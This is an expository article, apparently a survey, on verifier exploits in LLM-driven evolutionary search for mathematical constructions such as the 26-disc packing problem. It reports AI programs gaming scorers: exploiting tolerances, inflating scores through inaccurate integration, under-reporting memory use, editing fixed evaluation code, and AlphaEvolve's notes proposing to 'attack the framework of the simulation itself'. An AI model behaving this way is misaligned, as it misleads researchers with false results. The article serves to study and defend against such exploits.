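# Numerical tolerance and verifier-code exploits in evolutionary search for mathematical constructions

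## Evolving programs that search for mathematical objects

Many open problems in mathematics involve finding an object that is extreme in some measurable way, such as a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or four-cycles, or 26 discs in a square whose radii add up to as much as possible. Such an object, given explicitly, is called a construction. Evolutionary program search looks for constructions using a large language model (LLM), an AI that produces text and code. The LLM usually rewrites programs that output or search for a construction, rather than proposing one directly. A fixed piece of code scores each result, and programs with good scores become the starting points for further rewriting.

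The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as an enhancement of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs.

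The verifier (called the "evaluator" in DeepMind's papers) is the fixed code that checks a construction against the problem's constraints and gives it a score. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a mathematician's account of working with AlphaEvolve, calls this code "immutable mathematics" because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment, whereas changing the evolved program changes the search strategy. Bérczi's toy example is packing N equal discs into a unit square. A program returns N centres, and the verifier scores them by the largest common radius they allow, which is the smaller of the shortest distance from any centre to a wall and half the shortest distance between two centres.

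In this example, a program cannot report a radius that is too large, because the verifier computes the radius from the centres. If the discs can differ in size, the program must also output the radii, and the verifier must check every pair of discs for overlap.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

The user describes the problem in words and supplies the verifier and an initial program, which can be very crude. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the model may change.

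1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, together with a few others that serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from the code of these programs, their scores, the problem description and any hints or literature that the user has added.
3. The LLM replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program and gives the text that should replace it. For very short programs the system can ask for a complete rewrite.
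4. The system applies the edits, which yields a child program, and runs the verifier on it. Users can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that poor programs drop out before the expensive ones.
5. The child program enters the database with its score, and later rounds may draw it as a parent.

The database handles selection, favouring high scores while preserving variety. Its design borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many types, and from island models, in which several populations evolve side by side. Many rounds run at once. In the 2025 experiments, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Bérczi's runs typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and recorded more than 5,000 candidates.

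The written problem description influences what the model suggests but does not directly affect selection, so a requirement that appears in the prompt but not in the verifier is not enforced.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

In the simplest use of the loop, each program builds one object directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, use graphs to explain the advantage of this approach. Many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck may not. Searching among programs therefore favours simple, structured answers. The drawback is that the search is slower. An LLM call also costs far more than adding an edge to a graph and rescoring it, so when scoring is cheap, a conventional search tests far more candidates for the same money.

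Search mode removes this handicap. Each evolved program is a search routine with a fixed time budget, which is 100 seconds in Georgiev and colleagues' example and 1,000 seconds in the white paper's. The routine receives the best construction found so far and tries to improve on it, and its score is the score of the best construction it finds. If altering and scoring one candidate takes 50 microseconds, a 100-second routine tests two million candidates from a single LLM call. A run with 5,000 such routines would test ten billion.

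Routines that search broadly tend to do best early in a run, and routines that refine a nearly finished object do best later. The final construction often comes from a chain of these routines, which makes the search hard to interpret, although anyone can still inspect the construction itself. If the verifier's arithmetic is wrong for a small set of candidates, and the error raises their scores, billions of tests guided by those scores are likely to find them. Georgiev and colleagues did observe what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

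In generalizer mode, the program must produce a construction for every value of a parameter n, and the verifier scores it over a range of values. One application was finding small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a space over a finite field that contain a line in every direction. The verifier averaged the normalised size over many large primes p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, slightly improving the earlier bound. Scores on a finite list of primes cannot prove a formula for every such prime, so Deep Think, another Google system, derived a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, formalised it in the proof checker Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof to formalise, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

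### What a construction proves

S₂₆ denotes the supremum of the sum of the radii over all packings of 26 non-overlapping discs in the unit square, which is the smallest number that no packing's sum exceeds. The sum for any valid packing is a lower bound on S₂₆, but a packing can't establish an upper bound because a better one might exist.

Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, gives lower and upper bounds on S₂₆, the largest possible sum of the radii. The lower bound, about 2.63598, comes from an explicit list of 26 centres and radii. A simple upper bound follows from the discs fitting into a square of area 1. Since π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), about 2.877. Agarwal lowers this to about 2.717 by dividing the square into one cell per disc and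 bounding the area of each cell from below. This argument applies to every packing and doesn't use the explicit one. A gap of about 0.081 remains between the lower and upper bounds, and the exact value of S₂₆ is unknown.

For a minimum, the direction is reversed. One of the problems in AlphaEvolve's trials concerns the largest constant C for which a certain inequality about the convolution of a function with itself holds for all non-negative functions. Each such function gives a ratio that C cannot exceed. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that C lies between 1.28 and 1.50992. A search for functions can lower only the upper bound. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the mathematicians who tested the system, describes a related use in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which is to quickly test conjectured inequalities for counterexamples. One counterexample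 refutes an inequality, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, though it may strengthen belief in it.

All of this depends on the object being valid. If two of the 26 discs overlap, the arrangement is not a packing, and the sum of its radii does not establish a lower bound for S₂₆. Shrinking the discs slightly may produce a valid packing, but the bound is then the smaller sum. The difference can matter because many records are broken by very small margins. For a problem of Erdős on overlapping sets, Novikov and colleagues report an improvement from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and a verifier error of two millionths would be enough to produce a false record of that size.

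### The 67-problem trial

From January to late May 2025, Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, and Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some open and some already solved. They wanted to see how well one tool could perform across many problems without an expert's attention to each, and they intended to report the failures too. They used search mode by default when they only wanted a good construction.

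Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports small improvements on the best known result in 23 cases, matches in 36, and worse results in the remaining eight. The white paper had reported new records on about 20% of a list of more than 50 problems and matches on about 75%. The two lists overlap, so the later figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

Georgiev and colleagues write that experts could probably have found some of the improvements with traditional methods. AlphaEvolve did best on constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found the time to look for. It struggled where the score did not change smoothly enough for gradual improvement, and they think it is the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Advice in the prompt helped a lot. On a problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets,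 the system at first fell well short of the known construction. For a second run, they added to the prompt that a set of the better size was possible, without saying how to build it, and AlphaEvolve eventually found several.

Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, but other users may need longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

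### Open reimplementations

DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, although by May 2026 it and Google Cloud were offering the system to businesses. Much of what outsiders know about how such searches behave comes from open versions. The first, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared on 20 May 2025, within days of the white paper, and had the same four components: a prompt builder, a set of LLMs, a pool of verifiers and a program database. In its demonstration on the 26 discs, the first program placed the discs in concentric rings. By generation 10 the search had produced a hexagonal arrangement, and by generation 100 staggered rows. The final program passed the whole problem to a standard numerical optimiser.

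Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* followed in September 2025 and aims to use far fewer programs, about 150 for the disc problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open framework, matched or passed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *ThetaEvolve* on OpenEvolve and added reinforcement learning, which updates the model during the search. With this method, a small open model did slightly better than AlphaEvolve on two problems. They list an "unhackable evaluator" among the things a user must prepare by hand.

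More systems arrived in 2026. *AdaEvolve* (2026) adjusts its search according to its progress so far, and was tested on 185 problems, only six of them in mathematical optimisation. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) builds on GigaEvo, an open framework from 2025. EvoX, SeaEvo, CORAL and SkyDiscover came out between February and May, and AlgoEvo in September. *AgentDiscover* (2026), from October, cites several of these and minimises the fixed machinery around the model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), also from October, gives the search to LLM agents that design and run experiments, and comes with published audits of the agents' access to the evaluation. Mathematicians also use the open versions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses OpenEvolve to search for matrices of zeros and ones that contain many ones but avoid certain patterns.

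### Rounding, and why verifiers have tolerances

A verifier for such matrices can work entirely with whole numbers, so its answer is exact. Distances and radii are often not whole numbers. Verifiers are typically Python programs, and Python stores non-integers in double precision, as a sign, a power of two, and 53 significant binary digits. This format can store a fraction exactly only if its denominator is a power of two. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains that the computer stores one tenth as 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵, which is very slightly too large. Each later operation can add a rounding error of up to about one part in 2⁵³, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the result.

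These errors are tiny, but they can decide a strict test. Take a disc of radius 0.1 centred at (0.2, 0.5) and a disc of radius 0.2 centred at (0.5, 0.5). They touch at the point (0.3, 0.5) and do not overlap, so the arrangement is valid. A strict verifier asks whether the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the radii. In double precision the two sides come out as follows:

| Quantity | True value | Computed value | As a fraction |
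|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.29999999999999998890 | 5404319552844595/2⁵⁴ |
| Sum of radii, 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004441 | 5404319552844596/2⁵⁴ |

The distance is too short by 2⁻⁵⁴, about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the verifier rejects a valid packing. Half of the shortfall comes from rounding in the addition. The other half exists before the calculation starts, because the stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large. The discs in memory therefore do overlap, by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

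Discs normally touch in this kind of problem, since a disc with free space all around it could grow and raise the score. The best packing known for 26 discs has 78 contacts, according to the record table that Agarwal cites. At each contact, a strict test compares two numbers that should be equal, so the result depends on the last binary digit. Many evolved programs also call numerical optimisers, which add further errors because they usually satisfy constraints only approximately.

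The usual remedy is a tolerance, an amount ε by which a construction may violate a constraint before the verifier rejects it. Two discs then pass if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii minus ε. Two packing checks printed in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) use ε = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 10⁻¹², which code comments attribute to numerical or floating-point error. Wang and colleagues note that OpenEvolve's verifier allows 10⁻⁶. This is roughly ten billion times the relative rounding error of a single operation. Any of these values would let the two touching discs through, along with discs that overlap by slightly less than ε.

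## What counts as an exploit of the verifier

A verifier that tolerates small overlaps will sometimes give a high score to something that is not a packing. The mathematical problem consists of a set X of valid constructions and a true score s(x) for each x in X. The verifier's code defines a set A of objects that it accepts and a score t(x) for each x in A. If higher scores are better, an exploit is an object x in A that either lies outside X, or lies in X and has t(x) > s(x). If lower scores are better, the inequality is reversed.

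Some verifiers therefore have no exploits. If every accepted object is valid and t(x) never exceeds s(x), no search can produce a false record, however long it runs. Such a verifier may still reject valid constructions or underrate them. Those errors can make a search miss discoveries, but any construction that passes is worth at least its score.

The definition applies to violations of any size. The two touching discs in the previous section overlap very slightly in the computer's memory, so a verifier that accepts them has, strictly speaking, accepted an exploit. This overlap is harmless, because shrinking one disc by a tiny amount makes the packing valid and barely changes the score.

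### Where exploits come from

One source is false acceptance, where an object outside X passes the test. Examples include discs that overlap and polygons whose corners nearly coincide. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a simple case from software. The evolved programs had to choose which entries of a language model's working memory to keep, within a fixed budget. The evaluator used the list of entries each program returned without checking its length, and two of the resulting policies kept every entry.

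A verifier overrates an object when the object is valid but its score is too high. This can happen when the verifier estimates a quantity it cannot compute exactly, such as an integral, or when its scores are noisy. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), an account of using OpenEvolve in combinatorics, describes a verifier that included an LLM. Repeated evaluations of the same program produced scores across the entire possible range. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will favour those that got lucky evaluations. Giving the LLM's score less weight reduced this problem but also weakened the penalty on pathological solutions.

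Sometimes the code accurately computes the wrong quantity. In a problem about triangle densities in graphs, for instance, the verifier measured the area under a curve that did not bound the right region. The verifier still accepts an invalid object or inflates the score, as it does with numerical errors. Extra digits reduce rounding error and a finer grid usually reduces estimation error, but neither corrects a wrong formula.

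Many verifiers subtract a penalty for each violation instead of simply accepting or rejecting. For these verifiers, the definition applies to the objects that the mathematicians would report as results. A well-chosen penalty can rule out exploits completely. One of the 67 problems asks for a large set of whole numbers between 1 and N such that ab + 1 is divisible by a square greater than 1 for all a and b in the set. Georgiev and colleagues scored a set by its size divided by N, minus the number of pairs that break the condition. The first term is at most 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so every set with a positive score is valid.

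A verifier can also repair an object before scoring it. For Sendov's conjecture, which concerns polynomials with all their roots in the unit disc, the verifier moved any root that lay outside the disc onto its edge. It then scored the repaired polynomial, so a program gained nothing by placing roots outside the disc.

### Tao's account and the "cheating phenomenon"

In his 5 November blog post *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, which shares its title with the 67-problem paper, Tao (2025) writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code. He says these exploits typically relied on degenerate solutions or on scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions, and that designing a verifier without such weaknesses took non-trivial human effort. He recommends using exact or interval arithmetic and scoring uncertain measurements by their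 worst case.

With a conservative score, the mathematicians could even leave some of the verifier's settings to the evolved program. For example, a computer estimates an integral with a finite sum, and someone has to choose how fine a grid to use. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose worked quite well, provided the score allowed for the possible error. Without that allowance, a program could raise its score by choosing a grid on which the error happens to be favourable.

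In the paper's conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues discuss the "cheating phenomenon" and give two examples of weaknesses in the set-up. One is a verifier that replaces a global constraint, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version, which they call "leaky". The other is unreliable answers from cheap LLMs.

Tao uses the word "exploit" slightly more broadly than the definition above. He includes inputs that score highly without being in the spirit of the problem, whereas the definition depends only on the problem as stated. Sidorenko's conjecture provides an example of the difference. It says, roughly, that among networks with a given number of links, those with evenly spread links contain the fewest copies of certain small patterns. A perfectly uniform network gives exact equality, so a search for counterexamples can settle there without finding one. Georgiev and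 colleagues changed what the search rewarded by adding a penalty for networks close to uniform. Under the definition above, the uniform network is a trivial solution rather than an exploit, because it is valid and the verifier scored it correctly.

### Surprising results from valid constructions

An unexpected score can also come from a mistake by the mathematicians. This happened with a problem of de Bruin and Sharma about polynomials of degree n whose roots z₁, …, zₙ add up to zero. The roots of the derivative, ξ₁, …, ξₙ₋₁, are called critical points. The problem asks for which non-negative numbers α and β the inequality

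Σ|ξⱼ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|zᵢ|⁴ + β (Σ|zᵢ|²)²

holds for every such polynomial. A single polynomial can rule out many pairs (α, β). Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs would survive, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. The score was minus the area of the surviving region within the unit square. The region remained larger than they had predicted.

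The polynomials suggested that the prediction was wrong, although a weak search would have had the same effect. For n = 5 and α = 0, the prediction was that the inequality would hold only if β was at least 0.28 (7/25). One of AlphaEvolve's polynomials has, after rescaling, four roots at 1 and one at −4. Its critical points are 1, three times over, and −3. The fourth powers of the critical points add up to 84, and the squares of the roots add up to 20, which is squared to give 400, so β must be at least 84/400, or 0.21. The search found no polynomial that required a larger β. The figure of 0.28 came from a standard inequality that is sharp only when a single root is non-zero. The mathematicians had overlooked that this is impossible here, because the roots must add up to zero. They conjectured corrected bounds, which Tang later proved. The polynomials were valid and the verifier had scored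 them correctly, so there was no exploit.

A result about sums and products is harder to classify. The problem is to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about √p, that has both few distinct sums and few distinct products. A known construction makes the larger of the two counts about N^(3/2). The verifier tried each program on several primes and averaged the exponents. For p near 10⁹, where N is about 31,600, AlphaEvolve found sets whose counts were slightly below N^(3/2).

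Deep Think's analysis showed that the program started from Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole. It selected those of limited size whose norm, a² + b², has only small prime factors, then mapped them to numbers modulo p. Georgiev and colleagues recognised this as a relative of a construction that Erdős and Szemerédi had used for ordinary integers. In that construction, the exponent is 2 minus a constant divided by log log N, so the advantage disappears as N grows, though extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, log log N is about 2.3 when N is 31,600 and reaches 10 only when N has more than 9,500 digits. They concluded that the gain came from the small size of N, helped by some minor features of the Gaussian integers, and would be negligible asymptotically.

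Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the mathematicians say they were looking for. If they wanted good sets for the primes tested, the sets are valid and their scores are correct, but if they wanted to lower the exponent for all large p, the verifier computed a different quantity from the one stated, and its score was too good. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses "claim drift" to mean moving from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it does not. On this view, passing a program test supports only the claim that the candidate meets the stated constraints.

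The same ambiguity arises in Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. A simple arrangement needs 2n − 2 tiles. When n = k², the minimum is k² + 2k − 3. For the contest's grid, where n = 2025, that is 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048. The prompt asked for a program that worked for every n, but the verifier scored programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. One of these, when run on other values of n, was optimal for some and worse for the rest.

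The program answers the contest question without an exploit, since 2025 is 45². But its score was too high by the standard of the prompt's instruction, because the average left out the sizes on which it did badly. Georgiev and colleagues point out that they rewarded only perfect squares, and that the best arrangement for those differs slightly from the one that works in general. Some of the programs reached the right answer without identifying the principle behind it.

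### Scores that are too good to be true

Some exploits can be detected without inspecting the object. If a theorem shows that s(x) ≤ U for every valid x, and the verifier reports t(x) > U, then x is either invalid or scored too high, so it is an exploit. This assumes that the theorem is correct and concerns the same quantity.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was of this kind. It asks how large the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be, relative to the square of the function's total size. The best known example gave 0.37, and a theorem ruled out anything above 0.411. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the numerical integration was inaccurate for them. The triangle-density error was discovered in the same way, since the exact answer was already known.

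On an open problem, an exploit can go undetected when its score falls between the record and the best proved bound, because a small false improvement looks the same as a true one. For the 26 discs, this gap is about 0.081, so a false packing could beat the record by several hundredths without contradicting Agarwal's theorem. For Erdős's overlap problem, where smaller is better, the proved lower bound is 0.379005 and AlphaEvolve's value is 0.380924, a gap hundreds of times larger than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous record.

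*Vulcan* (2025) reports a software example in which an evolutionary loop searched for rules that decide which items to discard from a full cache. After fifty rounds, the best rules appeared to beat a simple baseline by a believable 3% to 5.1%. Part of that gain came from rules that used extra memory for record-keeping and under-reported how much they used.

Running the search on a problem with a known optimum is a partial check on the verifier. In the Tammes problem, the goal is to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible, and the exact answer is known for 12 points. AlphaEvolve scored 1.05146222 for 12 points, which matches the optimum to eight decimal places. A higher score would have revealed a fault in the verifier, but a matching score is only limited evidence that the verifier is sound, because a search that finds no exploit with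 12 points may still find one with 200.

### How an exploit takes over a search

In search mode, each new routine starts from the best construction so far, so a single exploit can shape the rest of a run. If the exploit scores higher than any valid construction can, and the verifier scores valid constructions correctly, no valid construction can replace it. Every later routine then starts from the exploit and succeeds only if it raises the score further. A routine that finds a real improvement on the published record gets no credit, because it still scores below the exploit.

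The damage from a smaller exploit is harder to notice. If an exploit inflates the score by 10⁻⁵, it hides any genuine improvement smaller than that on the construction it started from. Correcting the verifier halfway through a run does not fix this by itself, because the inflated score stays in the database until someone recomputes it or removes the object.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population until further search is meaningless. In its system, Vesper, a separate LLM agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation, and any candidate it flags as a hack cannot become a parent. The agent's judgement may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the score.

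In the work on language-model memory, the leading program at iteration 1,073 of one run contained a scoring rule that the researchers considered a real discovery. The search later discarded it, and the program at iteration 1,264 got its score from a change to code that was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers went back to the earlier program and reported it as their result. They caution that with a single run they cannot tell a reliable discovery from a lucky one.

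### Does "cheating" imply intent?

Selection for high scores is enough to produce exploits, even if no part of the search represents the difference between the mathematical problem and the verifier's code. A search-mode routine can run without calling a language model, and it will drift towards invalid objects with high scores just as it would towards a good packing. A random search written by hand would do the same, given enough time.

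Some behaviour that looks dishonest may be innocent. In the language-model memory runs, the default prompt never mentioned the markers that separate editable code from fixed code, so an edit to the fixed part is weak evidence of an attempt to cheat. The programs in *Vulcan* consistently under-reported their memory use, but an LLM that is bad at counting could produce the same numbers, and the search would reward the error whether or not it was deliberate.

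In other cases, the model writes its plan down. When AlphaEvolve had to question guards in a logic puzzle, with cheap LLMs playing the guards, it proposed in its notes to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" instead of playing by the rules. Selection alone does not explain this, because the model had described both the intended task and an alternative, and had chosen the alternative. The experiments were not designed to test whether this amounts to intent in a fuller sense.

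A model isn't cheating just because it takes the verifier's code into account. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to stack blocks so that the top one reached as far as possible beyond the edge of a table. In its notes, the model referred to the scoring function's tolerance by name and calculated that the blocks should sit back from the theoretical limit by twice that amount. The resulting stack reached slightly less far than the ideal one but was safely valid. A model that can reason this way about a tolerance could also use it to exceed the theoretical limit and still pass the check.

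The definition of an exploit does not depend on intent, because an overlapping packing proves nothing about S₂₆, however it was produced. Intent matters more for prevention. If selection is blind, fixing the weaknesses that a numerical search can reach may be enough. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes the risk as particularly acute when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation code.

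## Circle packing and inequalities checked up to a tolerance

Packing 26 discs is the most common test problem for systems that evolve programs. Verifiers allow different amounts of overlap, so two published scores may not be comparable. Simple geometry shows how much a tolerance can add to the score and how to remove the overlaps from any packing that passed.

### How much a tolerance can add

Suppose a verifier allows an error of ε in every test. A disc with centre (x, y) and radius r passes the boundary tests if x − r and y − r are at least −ε, and x + r and y + r are at most 1 + ε. Two discs pass the overlap test if they overlap by at most ε. Let T be the sum of the radii of n discs that pass all these tests.

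Now subtract ε/2 from every radius and leave the centres alone. The sum of any two radii falls by ε, so no two discs overlap. A disc that stuck out of the square by up to ε now sticks out by at most ε/2, so all the discs lie in a slightly larger square, with side 1 + ε. They form an exact packing of that square, and their radii add up to T − nε/2. If S is the largest possible sum in the unit square, then the largest possible sum in the larger square is (1 + ε)S. Therefore

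T ≤ (1 + ε)S + nε/2.

(If a radius is smaller than ε/2, dropping that disc instead preserves the inequality.) No smaller bound is possible, because enlarging an optimal packing by a factor of 1 + ε about the centre of the square and then adding ε/2 to each radius gives discs that pass every test and reach the bound.

The tolerance can thus raise the best score by ε(S + n/2). For 26 discs nobody knows S, but it lies between 2.63598 and Agarwal's upper bound of about 2.717, so the gain is between 15.6ε and 15.8ε. Of this, 13ε comes from the larger radii and the rest from the larger square. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can add about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the score, and one of 10⁻⁹ about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

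This calculation assumes that every radius is non-negative, which the verifier has to test separately, and that the tests compare lengths. Written definitions often compare squares instead, to avoid square roots. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), for example, requires the squared distance between two centres to be at least the square of the sum of the radii. If a verifier applies the tolerance to these squares, two discs whose radii add up to ρ can overlap by about ε/(2ρ). The average radius in the best packings is about 0.1, so a typical overlap could be 2.5ε. Tiny discs could overlap much more, and two discs with ρ no larger than √ε could share a centre, such as two discs of radius 0.0005 when ε = 10⁻⁶.

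### Repairing a tolerated packing

The same steps turn any tolerated packing into an exact one. Subtract ε/2 from each radius, move the larger square so that its corner is at the origin, and divide all coordinates and radii by 1 + ε. The result is a packing of the unit square with sum

(T − nε/2)/(1 + ε).

For 26 discs, this repair lowers the score by about 15.6ε. A packing that passes within the tolerance therefore sets a new record if its score exceeds the old exact record by more than that amount, and nobody has to check the individual overlaps. If the margin is smaller, someone has to carry out the repair and check whether the repaired packing still beats the record.

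Many packings use only a small part of the tolerance, so it is usually better to measure the largest violation δ in the packing and use it in place of ε. A simpler repair subtracts δ from every radius and leaves the square as it is, which lowers the sum of the radii by 26δ instead of 15.6δ. A more careful repair keeps the centres fixed and recomputes the best radii. Every constraint is then a linear inequality in the radii, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

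A verifier could also make this repair before scoring, as the one for Sendov's conjecture did with stray roots, so that slightly imprecise output would still earn a useful score. The repair would still have some rounding error, but around 10⁻¹⁶ rather than 10⁻⁶.

### What each system allowed and reported

A problem statement doesn't show what tolerance the verifier uses. *OpenEvolve* states that no circles may overlap, but its verifier accepts overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶. *Escher-Loop* (2026) also defines the 26-disc task by exact inequalities, but its code may not enforce them exactly. The strict scores in the table come from tests with zero tolerance, except those marked "at least", which come from applying the repair formula.

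| System or run | Tolerance | Most it can add | Score with tolerance | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first publication | 0 | 0 | n/a | 2.63586276 |
| OpenEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2.634 | about 2.634 |
| AlfredEvolve | 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.635983 | at least 2.63598 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.635983099011548 | 2.6359828390115476 |
| ShinkaEvolve, strict run | 0 | 0 | n/a | 2.63597770931127 |
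| ThetaEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6359857 | 2.63598308 |

The developer alfredclwong wrote AlfredEvolve, an independent reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, a couple of months after the original's release. Its prompt included the verifier's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and the rule that invalid packings would score zero. The figure of about 2.634 for OpenEvolve comes from the developer's statement that its result was 99.94% of AlphaEvolve's.

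Sakana AI used OpenEvolve's verifier for ShinkaEvolve's main run, then found that subtracting 10⁻⁸ from each radius made the packing pass AlphaEvolve's strict test. So no two discs overlapped by more than 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of what the verifier allowed. A program that used the whole tolerance could have scored about 2.635999. The evolved program probably required its optimiser to find discs that do not overlap at all, with the small violations coming from the optimiser's error.

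The researchers also ran the search again with AlphaEvolve's strict verifier. This run needed more samples and reached 2.6359777, 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ less than the repaired result of the main run. They conclude that a relaxed version of a task can guide the search, with an exact repair afterwards. The results support this for the 26 discs, but only weakly, because there was just one run of each kind. Subtracting 2 × 10⁻⁷ from every radius in the best known packing would give about the strict score, so the second search may have found the same arrangement and shrunk the discs slightly to pass the verifier.

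Wang and colleagues treat the tolerant and strict versions as separate tasks. They trained ThetaEvolve on the tolerant version, then shrank the radii to get a strict result. The highest score under the tolerance, 2.6359857, is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ above their strict result. This is about a sixth of the most the tolerance can add, so here the overlaps contributed noticeably to the score.

### Which records are larger than the tolerance effect

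AlphaEvolve's first result replaced a record listed online to three decimals as 2.634. Even if the old value was almost 2.635, AlphaEvolve improved it by at least 0.0008. That is more than fifty times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add, and AlphaEvolve's verifier had no tolerance.

The later increase from 2.63586 to 2.63598 is also too large to be explained by a 10⁻⁶ tolerance, since 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ is nearly eight times the tolerance's possible effect. Wang and colleagues noted that their best packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's first one even if 10⁻⁶ were subtracted from every radius.

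The next record is much less clear. ThetaEvolve's strict score exceeds ShinkaEvolve's by 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 65 times smaller than what their verifiers' tolerance can add. Because both scores are strict, the improvement is valid as a lower bound. But Sakana AI's repair had lowered ShinkaEvolve's score by 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the whole difference. Before repair, the scores differed by much more, but only because ThetaEvolve's overlaps were larger. Wang and colleagues describe the two solutions as visually close. ThetaEvolve probably found the same arrangement as ShinkaEvolve, and its record probably reflects a gentler repair.

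The effect carries over into later comparisons. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which trains a model on a single problem while solving it, lists ShinkaEvolve at 2.635982 and a later AlphaEvolve result at 2.635983, an apparent difference of one unit in the sixth decimal place. But ShinkaEvolve's tolerated score also begins with 2.635983, and Sakana AI's repair lowered it to just below that value.

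Tolerances can also distort comparisons between methods. ThetaEvolve's best score under the tolerance was 2.6359857 with reinforcement learning and 2.6359834 without it. The tolerance could easily produce this difference of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning found a better packing. The averages over three runs differ by 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the tolerance could produce. Most of this gap comes from one run without reinforcement learning that ended with a worse packing, at 2.6358957.

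Published reports sometimes disagree about tolerances and scores. Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, whereas Sakana AI gives it as 10⁻⁶ in its paper. In one place, Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.635983283, which matches neither of the two values that Sakana AI reports for its main run. A packing with this score that met the constraints exactly would beat the record that Wang and colleagues claim for themselves, so the figure is more likely a score that relied on the tolerance or a misprint.

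### AlphaEvolve's truncated numbers and later refinements

AlphaEvolve could improve on its published 2.63586, which many systems have since beaten. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the original publication used a simplified construction with truncated values because the record website gave only three decimals, and this was enough to improve the third. Others then refined the construction. A brief further experiment with AlphaEvolve produced a packing that surpassed those refinements, and the team released it at full precision.

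Georgiev and colleagues think the later gains come largely from using more computation. Wang and colleagues think their packing is a different arrangement, because it is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's first one looks almost symmetric. Both explanations could be true. But beating the truncated number is weak evidence that one search system is better than another, since AlphaEvolve easily beat it too once its users wanted more digits.

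Some later prompts shorten the number further. The prompt in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), a study of how to allocate computation in such searches, gives AlphaEvolve's sum as 2.635, and Wang and colleagues set their model the same target. A program that reaches 2.6351 would appear to have beaten AlphaEvolve, although its packing would be worse than the first published one.

### Results from classical solvers

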